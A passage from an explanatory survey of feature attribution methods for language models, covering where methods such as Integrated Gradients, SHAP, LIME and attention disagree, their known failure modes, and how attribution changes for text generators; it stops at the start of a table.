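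Agreement drops much further on a transformer. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They used two datasets of film reviews and three of text pairs, where the model judges, for example, whether one sentence implies another. They ran LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its value on a baseline. They also ran Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, two approximations of SHAP that build on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively, and tested attention weights, using attention rollout for DistilBERT. The table gives the range of average τ across datasets, based on 500 texts per dataset and three separately trained copies of each model.

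| Methods compared | BiLSTM, film reviews | BiLSTM, text pairs | DistilBERT, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.86 to 0.87 | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 to 0.81 | 0.22 to 0.40 | 0.04 to 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 to 0.87 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.22 |
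| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.21 to 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.29 |
| Attention and any of the others | 0.11 to 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.32 | 0.05 to 0.27 |

On film reviews, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT put roughly nine in ten word pairs in the same order for the BiLSTM, but only a little over half for DistilBERT. The methods and reviews were the same, so the difference came from the model. Stronger interactions between words in the transformer would explain it, but Neely and colleagues didn't measure these.

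Kendall's τ can also mislead, because it counts every pair of words equally and can be low even when methods agree on the most important word. In one review, nearly every method highlighted the word "technically" and the heatmaps looked similar, yet the average τ was 0.01. A sentence of 20 words has 190 word pairs, and only 19 include any given word. If two methods agree on the most important word and order the rest at random, τ will be about 0.1.

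### How many words, and which word in the phrase

Comparing only the top k tokens excludes filler words, but the result depends on k. Overlap becomes perfect once k reaches the length of the text. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), which compared methods on text summarisation, found that feature agreement rose as k went from 2 to 11, while rank agreement started at around 0.2 and fell.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) examined this effect on DistilBERT in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, using sentence pairs in which people had marked about four important words. For each token that at least one method selected, they calculated the fraction of methods that selected it, then averaged these fractions. For two methods, an average of 0.5 means no overlap and 1 means identical selections. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed most, especially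 at small k, and pairs that included Integrated Gradients or gradient times input agreed least. In Krishna and colleagues' news classifier, by contrast, the gradient methods agreed with each other.

As a remedy, Kamp and colleagues let k vary. They keep a token only if its score is higher than both neighbours' scores and the sentence average. The gain in agreement is tiny, though the paper's title says that this "consolidates" disagreement. Compared with a fixed k of 4, agreement summed over each method's pairings with other methods rose by 0.02 for gradient times input and 0.01 for Integrated Gradients. The flexible rule also selects about seven tokens for Integrated Gradients, and larger selections overlap more easily.

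Some of the disagreement is about which word in a phrase gets the credit. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, examined 1,963 determiner-noun phrases, such as "the ships", that several methods all selected. The plain gradient selected the noun in 99% of them. Gradient times input selected the determiner in nearly half of those cases. Roughly a tenth of the tokens that Integrated Gradients and gradient times input ranked in their top four were punctuation. Both sentences in almost every example end with a full stop, so the full stops can hardly have helped the model choose an answer. The methods may be selecting tokens near an important word instead of the word itself.

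If methods pick different words within the same phrases, they should agree more on phrases than on tokens. Average agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.69 when Kamp and colleagues counted phrases instead of tokens, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for random selections. But those random selections assume four tokens per text, and the flexible rule often picks more. The researchers also shuffled each method's own scores, which is a fairer comparison. Average agreement between the shuffled scores is about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases, so the methods' actual agreement exceeds chance by roughly 0.03 in both cases. The evidence that methods prefer different words within a phrase is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they agree on the phrases. Those differences matter in a task like sentiment analysis, where one method might pick "terrible" and another "film".

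### Larger models

There is less evidence on current text generators, and most of it consists of examples. In *DMDIntel* (2026), SHAP and Integrated Gradients give different top words for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. SHAP's are much closer to the insults and slurs that people would expect for a hate-speech sentence. However, the paper promotes a competing method, and its examples are only a handful of sentences. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares a gradient score with a version of the same score averaged along the path that Integrated Gradients uses. The averaged version assigned nearly all the importance to the first few tokens of the text.

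Some users ask the model which inputs mattered, but its answers can also conflict with attribution methods. On tables of financial data, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) checked whether Google's Gemma-2-9B and SHAP agreed on the direction of a feature's effect. They agreed 50% of the time, no better than chance, and 57% when the model also had to give reasons. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked models both to score features and to name changes that would alter their answer. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1, the changed features overlapped little with the high-scoring ones, while Claude-4.6 was more consistent.

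Methods in a neighbouring field, training data attribution, also cluster by family, as in Neely and colleagues' table. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 of these methods, which find the training examples behind a language model's output. Methods of the same type largely agreed, but methods of different types were not interchangeable.

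### Choosing between conflicting scores

The methods may disagree less than they appear to about the name "eastwood", which Bastings and colleagues found in a film review. The highest score came from the gradient norm, which is never negative. The two lowest came from gradient times input and LIME, which produce signed scores, as does Integrated Gradients, the method in the middle. The lowest signed score in a sentence can be a large negative number. If it was here, three of the four methods would agree that the name mattered, and two would show that it pushed against "positive". Krishna and colleagues rank features by size regardless of sign, so their measure would count that as agreement, while a ranking from most positive to most negative would count it as total disagreement.

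Few practitioners seem to investigate conflicts this way. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies (24 according to the paper's introduction) pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicts whether a criminal defendant is at high risk of reoffending. When participants saw a disagreement, they could rely on either method or on neither. They chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, another third were that the explanation matched intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

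For someone hunting shortcuts, intuition is a bad guide, because the explanation that exposes a shortcut will look like the wrong one.

The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of practitioners either use arbitrary rules of thumb or don't know how to resolve disagreements. It comes from the 14 participants who said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm, and five had no method. The other two proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model. Fourteen people are too few for a precise percentage, but nothing in their answers suggests that the profession has a settled procedure.

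### The attention debate

Researchers have also used agreement as a test of correctness, most prominently for attention weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should correlate with other measures of importance. They trained BiLSTMs with an attention layer on classification and question-answering datasets. The average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and the effect of removing each word. In a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging, the correlation with gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. The gap makes sense because only the BiLSTM mixes information from neighbouring words into the vectors that attention weights.

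Jain and Wallace's second argument was that very different attention weights can give the same output. In one negative film review, the model attended to "waste". They moved the attention to "was" and got the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They concluded that nobody should cite "waste" as the reason for the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the argument based on replacement weights. They objected that no trained model had produced those weights, which were inserted by hand, separately for each text, after the attention layer was disconnected from the rest of the network. They also argued that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so an alternative doesn't refute it.

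They then tested attention without comparing it to other attribution methods. On some datasets, forcing equal attention on all words barely hurt performance, so attention can't explain much about the model there. On news topics, for example, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. They also gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On long film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with those weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to make the same predictions with different attention. The original weights therefore carry information about which words are useful for prediction, but the BiLSTM itself may not have relied on those words. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides of the debate relied mainly on experiments.

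Token rankings can also vary when a model's weights change slightly, which complicates comparisons between methods. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten copies of DistilBERT with small random changes to the attention weights. The copies' token rankings had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.64, although the added noise was larger than the changes fine-tuning makes.

Neely and colleagues challenged the argument, which Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted, that attention's weak correlation with other methods counts against it. On DistilBERT, attention correlates with other methods about as poorly as unrelated methods correlate with each other, so there is no consensus to judge it against. Rankings can also differ while the heatmaps look alike, as with "technically". Judging a method by its correlation with others also assumes that one ideal ranking exists, which is doubtful when,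 for example, two words contradict each other and neither matters without the other.

Neely and colleagues' case is strongest for transformers. On the BiLSTM with film reviews, the other methods largely agree and attention is the clear outlier, which gives some support to Jain and Wallace's finding for the kind of model they studied. Even there, attention might differ because it measures something else. Neely and colleagues also describe research that altered a BiLSTM to make attention correlate better with Integrated Gradients and presented the result as an improvement in faithfulness, meaning how accurately an attribution reflects what the model did. If Integrated Gradients is wrong about that model, the altered attention reproduces its errors. Neely and colleagues advise having people check explanations against their intuition for the task, but this again runs into the problem with shortcuts.

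Kamp and colleagues argue, cautiously, that agreement between methods is evidence of faithfulness. In science, a result confirmed by different techniques is more likely to be right, so a method that disagrees with most others is more likely to be unfaithful. They therefore suspect that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are unfaithful, because their scores often agreed with other methods no more than shuffled versions of the same scores did. But they warn that some methods agree by design. LIME and SHAP both score words by running the model on damaged texts, so if the model behaves unusually on such texts, both can be wrong together. Agreement also doesn't help a user who misreads what the methods measure. Removal and the gradient both gave "awful" a score of 0 in the earlier example, but a developer would be wrong to take this as proof that the classifier ignores the word.

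### When a conflict reveals an error

Disagreement proves an error when both methods are trying to compute the same quantity. If two estimates of one word's Shapley value are 0.4 and −0.2, at least one must be off by 0.3 or more, whatever the true value is. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, yet on DistilBERT their rankings barely correlate. At least one of the two rankings must be far from the ranking by true Shapley values. (The errors in the scores themselves could still be small if many words nearly tie.)

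Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP are an even closer match. With a single baseline and no added noise, both average gradients along the same line, Integrated Gradients at evenly spaced points and Grad-SHAP at random ones, so their scores should converge with enough points. A τ of around 0.5 then suggests too few points. A developer can check by running the method again with more points or another random seed. If the scores change, the disagreement is at least partly noise.

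When methods target different quantities, as removal and keeping a word alone do, both can be right.

Some researchers propose combining several methods into one score. If the methods estimate the same quantity and their errors are independent, averaging cancels some of the noise, but so does running one method for longer. Averaging can't remove an error that all the methods share.

Averaging scores that measure different things produces a number that may not answer any question a practitioner has. In the "not bad" model, removing "bad" gives it a score of 3 and keeping only "bad" gives it −3. The average is 0, which happens to equal the Shapley value but doesn't show that the word's effect reverses with context. With "over the moon", removal gives each word 1 and keeping it alone gives 0, so the averages add up to 1.5, although the total to explain is only 1. Averages also depend on which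 methods are included, so adding another variant of the gradient method moves the result towards the gradient scores.

Averaging the four ranks of "eastwood" would put the name in the lower half of the sentence's word ranking and make it look unremarkable. The developer would learn more by replacing it with other names, in this review and many others, and checking whether the model's score changes.

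## Known ways in which attribution scores go wrong

A developer who has settled on one definition of importance and one method can still get misleading scores. Researchers found most of the faults that cause this on image models or on classifiers about the size of BERT. Some of these faults also affect current text generators, but others have been shown only on the older models.

### Saturation

The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a gradient of 0 at x = 2, although increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Language models contain many functions that level off like this. If a model gives its next token a probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to that token's logit is 1 − p, which is only 0.001 at p = 0.999. The gradients used to explain a prediction therefore shrink as its probability approaches 1.

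The order of the scores changes when one word's effect has levelled off and another's hasn't, which is why the gradient method ranked "slow" above "awful" and "dreadful". If all the scores shrink together, their order needn't change.

Integrated Gradients repairs the ReLU example. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, propose a different repair for text generators:

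sᵢ = Mᵢ · (β·Sᵢ + γ·Iᵢ)

Here Mᵢ traces attention from token i to the output, Sᵢ measures second derivatives (how fast the gradient changes), Iᵢ is the change in the predicted distribution when the token is masked, and β and γ are weights. The second derivatives help less than the paper suggests. One of its examples is log(1 + exp(z)) for z far below zero. At z = −10 the gradient and the second derivative are both about 0.00005, yet moving z to 0 raises the output from almost nothing to 0.69. In the ReLU example, the second derivative is exactly 0. Both derivatives depend only on how the function behaves very close to the input. The masking term can detect the effect they miss, but masking is a removal method and has the same problems as other removal methods.

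*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while people usually want to know the effect of removing a word. The gradient is a fair guide to that effect only if the model is roughly linear in between, which ordinary training does not encourage. Since the softmax formula applies to any text generator, saturation must occur in current ones too, but it is much less clear how often it changes which words rank highest.

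### No neutral baseline

Integrated Gradients multiplies each input's average gradient by xᵢ − bᵢ, its difference from the baseline. A token that matches the baseline at its position therefore scores 0, however much it affects the model's output. If the baseline is a row of full stops, every full stop in the review scores 0.

The usual baselines avoid real words, but a language model still responds to them. An all-zero embedding doesn't correspond to any token. Padding tokens bring the texts in a batch to equal length, and software normally makes the model ignore them, so the model hasn't been trained to process a row of them. BERT's mask token has a definite meaning from pretraining, where it marked a gap for the model to fill, but later training for a task such as sentiment classification usually leaves it out. Most GPT-style generators have no mask token.

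Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, describe a case in which someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. Each score is f(word) − f(mask), where f is the model's probability that the input is positive, but the training data contained nothing about what f(mask) should be. Suppose two copies trained with different random seeds both give "decent" a 0.7 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other gives it 0.8. "Decent" then scores +0.2 in the first copy and −0.1 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

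One fix is to average the scores over many baselines drawn from real data, so that every baseline is a text somebody could have written, as *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) explains. *XU-RS* (2026) does this on recent models to find which words in a multiple-choice question affect a measure of the model's uncertainty. It uses 256 training prompts as baselines for SmolLM3 and three collections of 1,024 prompts each for Llama.

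The scores still depend on which texts the developer collects. They also measure only a word's effect relative to whatever the other prompts have in the same position. If most of the prompts start with "Which", a "Which" at the start of the question gets a low score even if the model's answer depends on it.

Fixed baselines are still used. *XU-RS* checks its top-ranked tokens by setting their embeddings to zero. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses zero vectors to test attributions on models including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B.

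### Points between words

Integrated Gradients feeds the model inputs between a zero baseline and the review, such as 0.4 times the embedding of "awful", which isn't the embedding of any word. In the earlier example, changing the classifier's formula only for such inputs moved the scores of "awful" and "dreadful" from 1/2 each to 1/3 and 2/3.

The shift can be much larger. That change amounted to adding c·ad(1 − a) to a + d − ad, with c = 1. The added term is 0 for every real review, whatever c is, but the averaged gradients become:

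- "awful": 1/2 − c/6
- "dreadful": 1/2 + c/6

With c = 3, "awful" gets a score of 0 and "dreadful" gets 1. With c = 9, they get −1 and 2. The scores always add up to 1, so the completeness check won't detect the change. Training on real reviews won't remove the term either.

Llama models rescale each vector by its own size before every block, as Ferrando and colleagues explain. An embedding at half its length therefore gives the first attention block almost the same input as it does at full length. Much of that block's response to the embedding happens near the zero end of the path, where evenly spaced steps can easily miss it.

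Sanyal and Ren's Discretized Integrated Gradients (2021), one of two adaptations to text that Ferrando and colleagues mention, bends the path so that it passes close to the embeddings of real words. The path doesn't pass exactly through them because each number in the embedding has to keep moving in one direction, so the algorithm adjusts the embeddings of the words it picks. All positions also change at once, so the intermediate "sentences" are strings of loosely related words. Each word's embedding is more like those the model was trained on, but the text as a whole may not be.

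Enguehard's Sequential Integrated Gradients, from 2023, moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. This sounds like a refinement of the path, but the path drops out entirely. Only token i changes, so the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

sᵢ = f(x) − f(x with token i replaced by the baseline)

before any final rescaling. That is simply the removal score, which two forward passes can compute without gradients. Points between words no longer matter, but "awful" and "dreadful" are back to 0 each, the scores no longer add up to the total, and the choice of baseline matters as much as ever.

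Pramanik and colleagues tested attribution methods on recent generative models using 2,000 paragraphs, each of which joins an unrelated story passage to a science passage containing the answer to a question. On GPT-J, LLaMA, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5, Integrated Gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41, while HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10. A negative score means that the method gave more weight to the story than to the marked words in the science passage.

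These figures are weak evidence. The measure compares a few marked words with the whole story passage, so a method that spread its scores evenly could also get a negative result. The measure can't exceed 1 for scores like HETA's, which are never negative and add up to 1, so the published numbers must be on some other scale. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the words that ought to matter, but the models being explained may not have used those words. Even if the figures are accurate, a poor result could come from the choice of baseline or path, or from using too few steps.

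### Sentences with holes in them

Removing words often produces off-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's output may then change because the text is damaged rather than because the word is missing.

In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun." Their classifier rates it positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the comma after "clearly" with padding lowers this to 0.890, so the comma appears to contribute a fair amount to the sentiment.

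Their repair is to fill the gap with plausible words and average the results:

f(x without i) = Σ_w P(w | rest of the sentence) · f(x with w in position i)

BERT supplies the probabilities. Replacing the comma with "not" lowers the classifier's output to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.2% there, so this replacement lowers the average by just 0.001, and the comma's score falls almost to zero. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so Kim and colleagues save time by skipping candidates with a probability below 0.00001. Across 500 explanations, words that people had tagged as neutral got an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when zeros replaced the words.

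Averaging over likely words can also give a low score to a word the model depends on. If a model responds only to "San" and that word is removed from "San Francisco", BERT will fill the gap with "San" again, so the model's output hardly changes and "San" gets almost no credit.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and treated a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the input was more familiar to the model. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or blocked attention to the missing words. For BERT on film reviews, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than mask tokens did. Filling the gaps with likely words often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best option, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues.

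Accuracy is a poor way to judge that last method, though, because if "a dull film" becomes "a great film", the new sentence is normal and the classifier should change its answer. Kim and colleagues also warn that BERT's guesses get worse as more words are missing, and in their test they replace at most 20% of the words.

A more thorough fix is to train the model on damaged inputs. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, keeping the label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but accuracy on damaged inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the removal methods nearly vanished. Hase and colleagues don't claim that this removes all influence of the random seed. It also doesn't help explain a model that is already in use, because retraining produces a different model. And if only "the" and "of"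 remain from a positive example, the model is trained to predict "positive" from those words, which could teach it new false associations.

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs apply the idea to a whole language model, their own Steerling-8B. The model learns by restoring texts in which anywhere from none to all of the tokens have been replaced with mask tokens, so masked words are a normal part of its input. A token's attribution score is the fall in the logit when that token is masked.

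A mask can be familiar to a model without being neutral, however. Steerling was trained to guess the word behind a mask, so it may well fill in "San" just as BERT does. Madsen and colleagues build the repair into pretraining, which took 1.2 trillion tokens here. They say developers can also add it when fine-tuning an existing model, though with weaker guarantees. The company reports benchmark results within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

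The measurements of this fault come from BERT, RoBERTa and older networks. Madsen and colleagues argue that it also affects current generative models, based on earlier studies and on how the models learn. Their argument is convincing for any model that wasn't trained on text with gaps, but it doesn't establish how large the errors are.

### Scores that survive a scrambled model

If a method gives the same scores for a trained model and for one with random weights, it can't explain what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of this kind for image classifiers. One replaces the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The other trains a second model on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares the two models' attributions.

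Plain gradients changed when layers were randomized, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through each ReLU, gave nearly the same picture no matter how many layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fell in between. The signs of their scores became random almost immediately, but the outline of a bird stayed visible.

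The object's outline appears in the attribution scores because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. For a linear model and an image with pixel values (0, 0, 1, 1), gradient times input gives (0, 0, w₃, w₄). The dark half scores 0 whatever the weights are, so the object's shape remains visible.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019), by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, traces another failure of Guided Backpropagation to its altered backward pass. Methods of this kind can amount to repeated multiplication by non-negative matrices. Suppose every layer multiplies by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). An explanation that starts as (1, 0) for one class becomes (2, 1), (5, 4), (14, 13) and then (41, 40). One that starts as (0, 1) for the other class ends as (40, 41). After four layers, the explanation hardly depends on the class being explained or on what the top layers contained. Methods that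 use true gradients or only the model's outputs don't have this problem. Nor does the LRP rule given earlier, at least in ReLU networks without biases, where it equals gradient times input.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged these tests. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. The method's original failure therefore depended partly on the task.

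Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, went further and showed that pure noise gets a nearly perfect result. The tests often compare pictures with a similarity measure called SSIM, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two pictures, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated random pictures have a covariance of about 0, so the factor is close to 0, and the test counts low similarity as good. A noisy method can pass because it is noisy.

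Binder and colleagues also argue that a good method *should* give partly similar results before and after the upper layers are scrambled. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change higher up can make that surface affect the output. Connections that skip layers preserve even more of the original signal. In an image network with such connections, the logits before and after scrambling one layer were clearly correlated. Transformers have these connections around every block, so the objection applies to them too. Several members of this team helped invent LRP, which does badly on the tests, but that doesn't affect whether their proof about noise is valid.

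Results on text differ again. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) scrambled a BERT sentiment classifier and found that Integrated Gradients scores lost nearly all resemblance to the originals. Each token's score adds up hundreds of positive and negative products, so the scores don't preserve an outline of the input. Integrated Gradients therefore avoided the problem found in image models, but only in a few examples on one classifier. By Binder and colleagues' argument, random noise would also have passed this test.

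Randomizing a model's weights can still rule out an attribution method. Binder and colleagues agree that attributions should depend on the weights, so a method whose scores stay the same when *every* layer is random is useless for debugging. But passing this test is little evidence that a method is good, and how much its scores change is even weaker evidence of how it ranks against other methods. Researchers also disagree about what a failing method shows. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that pictures from altered backward passes display the information the model used and aren't scores of the input.

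### Favourite positions and favourite words

A method might also give higher scores to certain positions or tokens regardless of the text. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for such biases using data with nothing to learn. They generated random sequences of 20 full stops and commas, gave them random labels, and trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on them with ten random seeds each. Both models performed at chance level. They then used six methods to identify the most important token in each of 1,000 test sequences.

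With no preference for any position, each should win 5% of the time. The table gives the distance between the actual distribution and an even one, where 0 means the two are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token, BERT | Token, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
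| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

On ModernBERT, which is newer than BERT, the plain gradient still very often gave the first token the highest score. Integrated Gradients scores depended less on position but favoured full stops over commas. On two further datasets, one mixing "table", "the" and full stops and the other using 20 different punctuation marks, scores for ModernBERT mostly showed weaker position preferences and stronger token preferences than scores for BERT.

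It is harder to tell whether the method is at fault. Chance-level accuracy shows that the model learned no useful rule, but its output could still depend more on the first token than on the tenth, and the gradient would then correctly reflect that dependence. Kamp and colleagues reply that the methods give different results on the same model, so the model can't be the only source. But methods that measure different things may give different results without any of them being biased.

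They also found that the method least like the others always had the strongest position preference, and suggest that outliers are more likely to be wrong. Much of this pattern is geometric, because if most methods are fairly close to an even distribution, the one furthest from it will usually be furthest from the other methods too.

On real text the preferences were smaller. Kamp and colleagues trained the same models to recognise statements about causes, using three-sentence texts with the sentences in all six possible orders. If a method follows the strongest signal regardless of position, each position should score highest a third of the time. BERT's explanations slightly favoured the last sentence, mostly in texts without a causal statement. With ModernBERT, on texts that did contain causal statements, LIME's distance from an even split was 0.01, while Partition SHAP's was 0.11.

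These measurements show a preference but don't correct it. A developer can use the same reordering test to check whether a high score moves with its word. There is some reason to do this for larger models. Kamp and colleagues cite work from 2023 that found strong attention to the first tokens of a text in large language models, whatever those tokens were. The path-averaged scores in *Jacobian Scopes* were also concentrated on the first tokens. Nobody seems to have repeated the full-stop experiment on models of that size.

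### Cues nobody was looking for

An attribution explains one prediction on one input. Suppose a classifier labels any review containing "eastwood" as positive, and one review in 500 contains the name. A developer who inspects attributions for 50 random reviews has about a 90% chance of never seeing the name, and would then miss the shortcut even if every score were accurate.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied models' reliance on spurious cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class. They computed attributions using gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated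 Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

When an image contained the tag, all four methods highlighted it. They did much worse with the blur, which has no sharp shape to highlight. On images without the cue, the attributions did not clearly show that anything was wrong with the model.

The methods also gave false positives. Adebayo and colleagues compared each attribution with an ideal one in which only the tag mattered. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's similarity to that ideal was 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a model that ignored it, so a highlighted tag did not show that the model relied on it.

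They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For the faulty model, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad. It was still 3 when SmoothGrad users had been warned about possible false cues. The only group that clearly rejected the faulty model had received the warning and used a different kind of tool, which tests a model for concepts that the user names.

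In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that the similarity figures are hard to interpret, since on one of them a random heatmap scored 0.965 and an ideal heatmap scored 1.0. They trained 100 models with a planted cue and 100 without, on simple synthetic shapes, and then trained a classifier to identify which group a model came from using a single heatmap. On models it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise. It also did well on heatmaps of images without the cue, if the images came from the affected class.

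So the heatmaps contain traces of the cue, though people often can't see them. But to train the detector, Cardozo and colleagues needed dozens of models with that same cue, which a developer who doesn't know what the problem is won't have.

All of this evidence comes from image models. Text may be easier in one respect, because people can recognize a strange word more easily than a faint blur. People noticed "Posting" and "Host" in the newsgroup classifier even when they hadn't suspected them, but "Posting" was common in that data. A rare name is less likely to turn up, and there is no single word to highlight for a cue such as length or tone. Sarpong and Commey add that people can manipulate attributions while barely changing the predictions.

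Adebayo and colleagues advise starting with a suspected cue, collecting inputs that contain it, and computing attributions for the class it should favour. Because this can produce false alarms, it makes sense to run the same inputs through a model known to ignore the cue, if there is one.

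## What changes when the model generates text

A sentiment classifier produces one score per review, so a developer has one output to explain. A text generator runs once for every token it writes. Each run produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks a token and adds it to the input for the next run. An answer of 200 tokens comes from 200 predictions, and every token but the last is both an output and an input.

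If x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, the log-probability of the whole answer is a sum:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

A developer could explain one term, a few of them or the total. In every term after the first, the input includes the generated prefix (the tokens already written), so the prefix can receive attribution scores just as the prompt can.

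Even the answer can vary, because most generators choose tokens partly at random. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by running a prompt 500 times and explaining the most frequent response. That works for short answers, but a page of text would hardly ever come out the same twice.

### Three ways to explain one translation

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" into French and writes "Le chien est noir". Suppose a developer wants to know where "noir" came from. Nguyen applies Integrated Gradients in three settings:

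- **Next token.** The prompt and the prefix can both receive scores. Most of the attribution goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next.
- **Prompt only.** The prefix stays fixed and only the prompt receives scores. "Black" now gets the highest.
- **Whole span.** The output is the full sentence "Le chien est noir", and again only the prompt receives scores.

With Integrated Gradients, keeping the prefix fixed means putting the real prefix into the baseline, so only the prompt's embeddings change along the path. The scores then add up to what the prompt contributes given that prefix.

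A different procedure is to score every token and then discard the scores on the generated prefix. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) does this with AttnLRP, averaging the scores over all generation steps and dropping those on generated tokens. The prompt tokens keep the ranking they had when attribution was split between them and the prefix, and the total no longer includes the prefix's share.

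The prompt-only setting can hide much of the influence of the word "French" in the instruction. Suppose that deleting it, with "Le chien est" still in place, lowers the probability of "noir" only from 0.9 to 0.8, since three French words already show which language to use. At the start of the answer, the same deletion lowers the probability of "Le" from 0.9 to 0.01. In log-probability, "French" gets a removal score of 0.12 for "noir" and 4.5 for "Le". "French" looks almost irrelevant to "noir", although without it the model would probably have written no French at all. The whole-span setting gives "French" a high score because it adds up the effects on all four words.

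### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen wants researchers to state five choices along with any set of scores. He calls these choices an Attribution Contract, and their initials spell SCOPE:

- **Score:** the number to explain, such as a logit or a log-probability.
- **Conditioning:** what stays fixed.
- **Output:** the token or stretch of text to explain.
- **Process:** how the model generates. Most models write from left to right, while a masked-diffusion model starts with masked positions and fills them in over many rounds.
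- **Eligible features:** which parts of the input can receive scores.

In the translation example, the model and the process are the same throughout. The settings differ as follows:

| Setting | Score | Stays fixed | Output | Eligible features |
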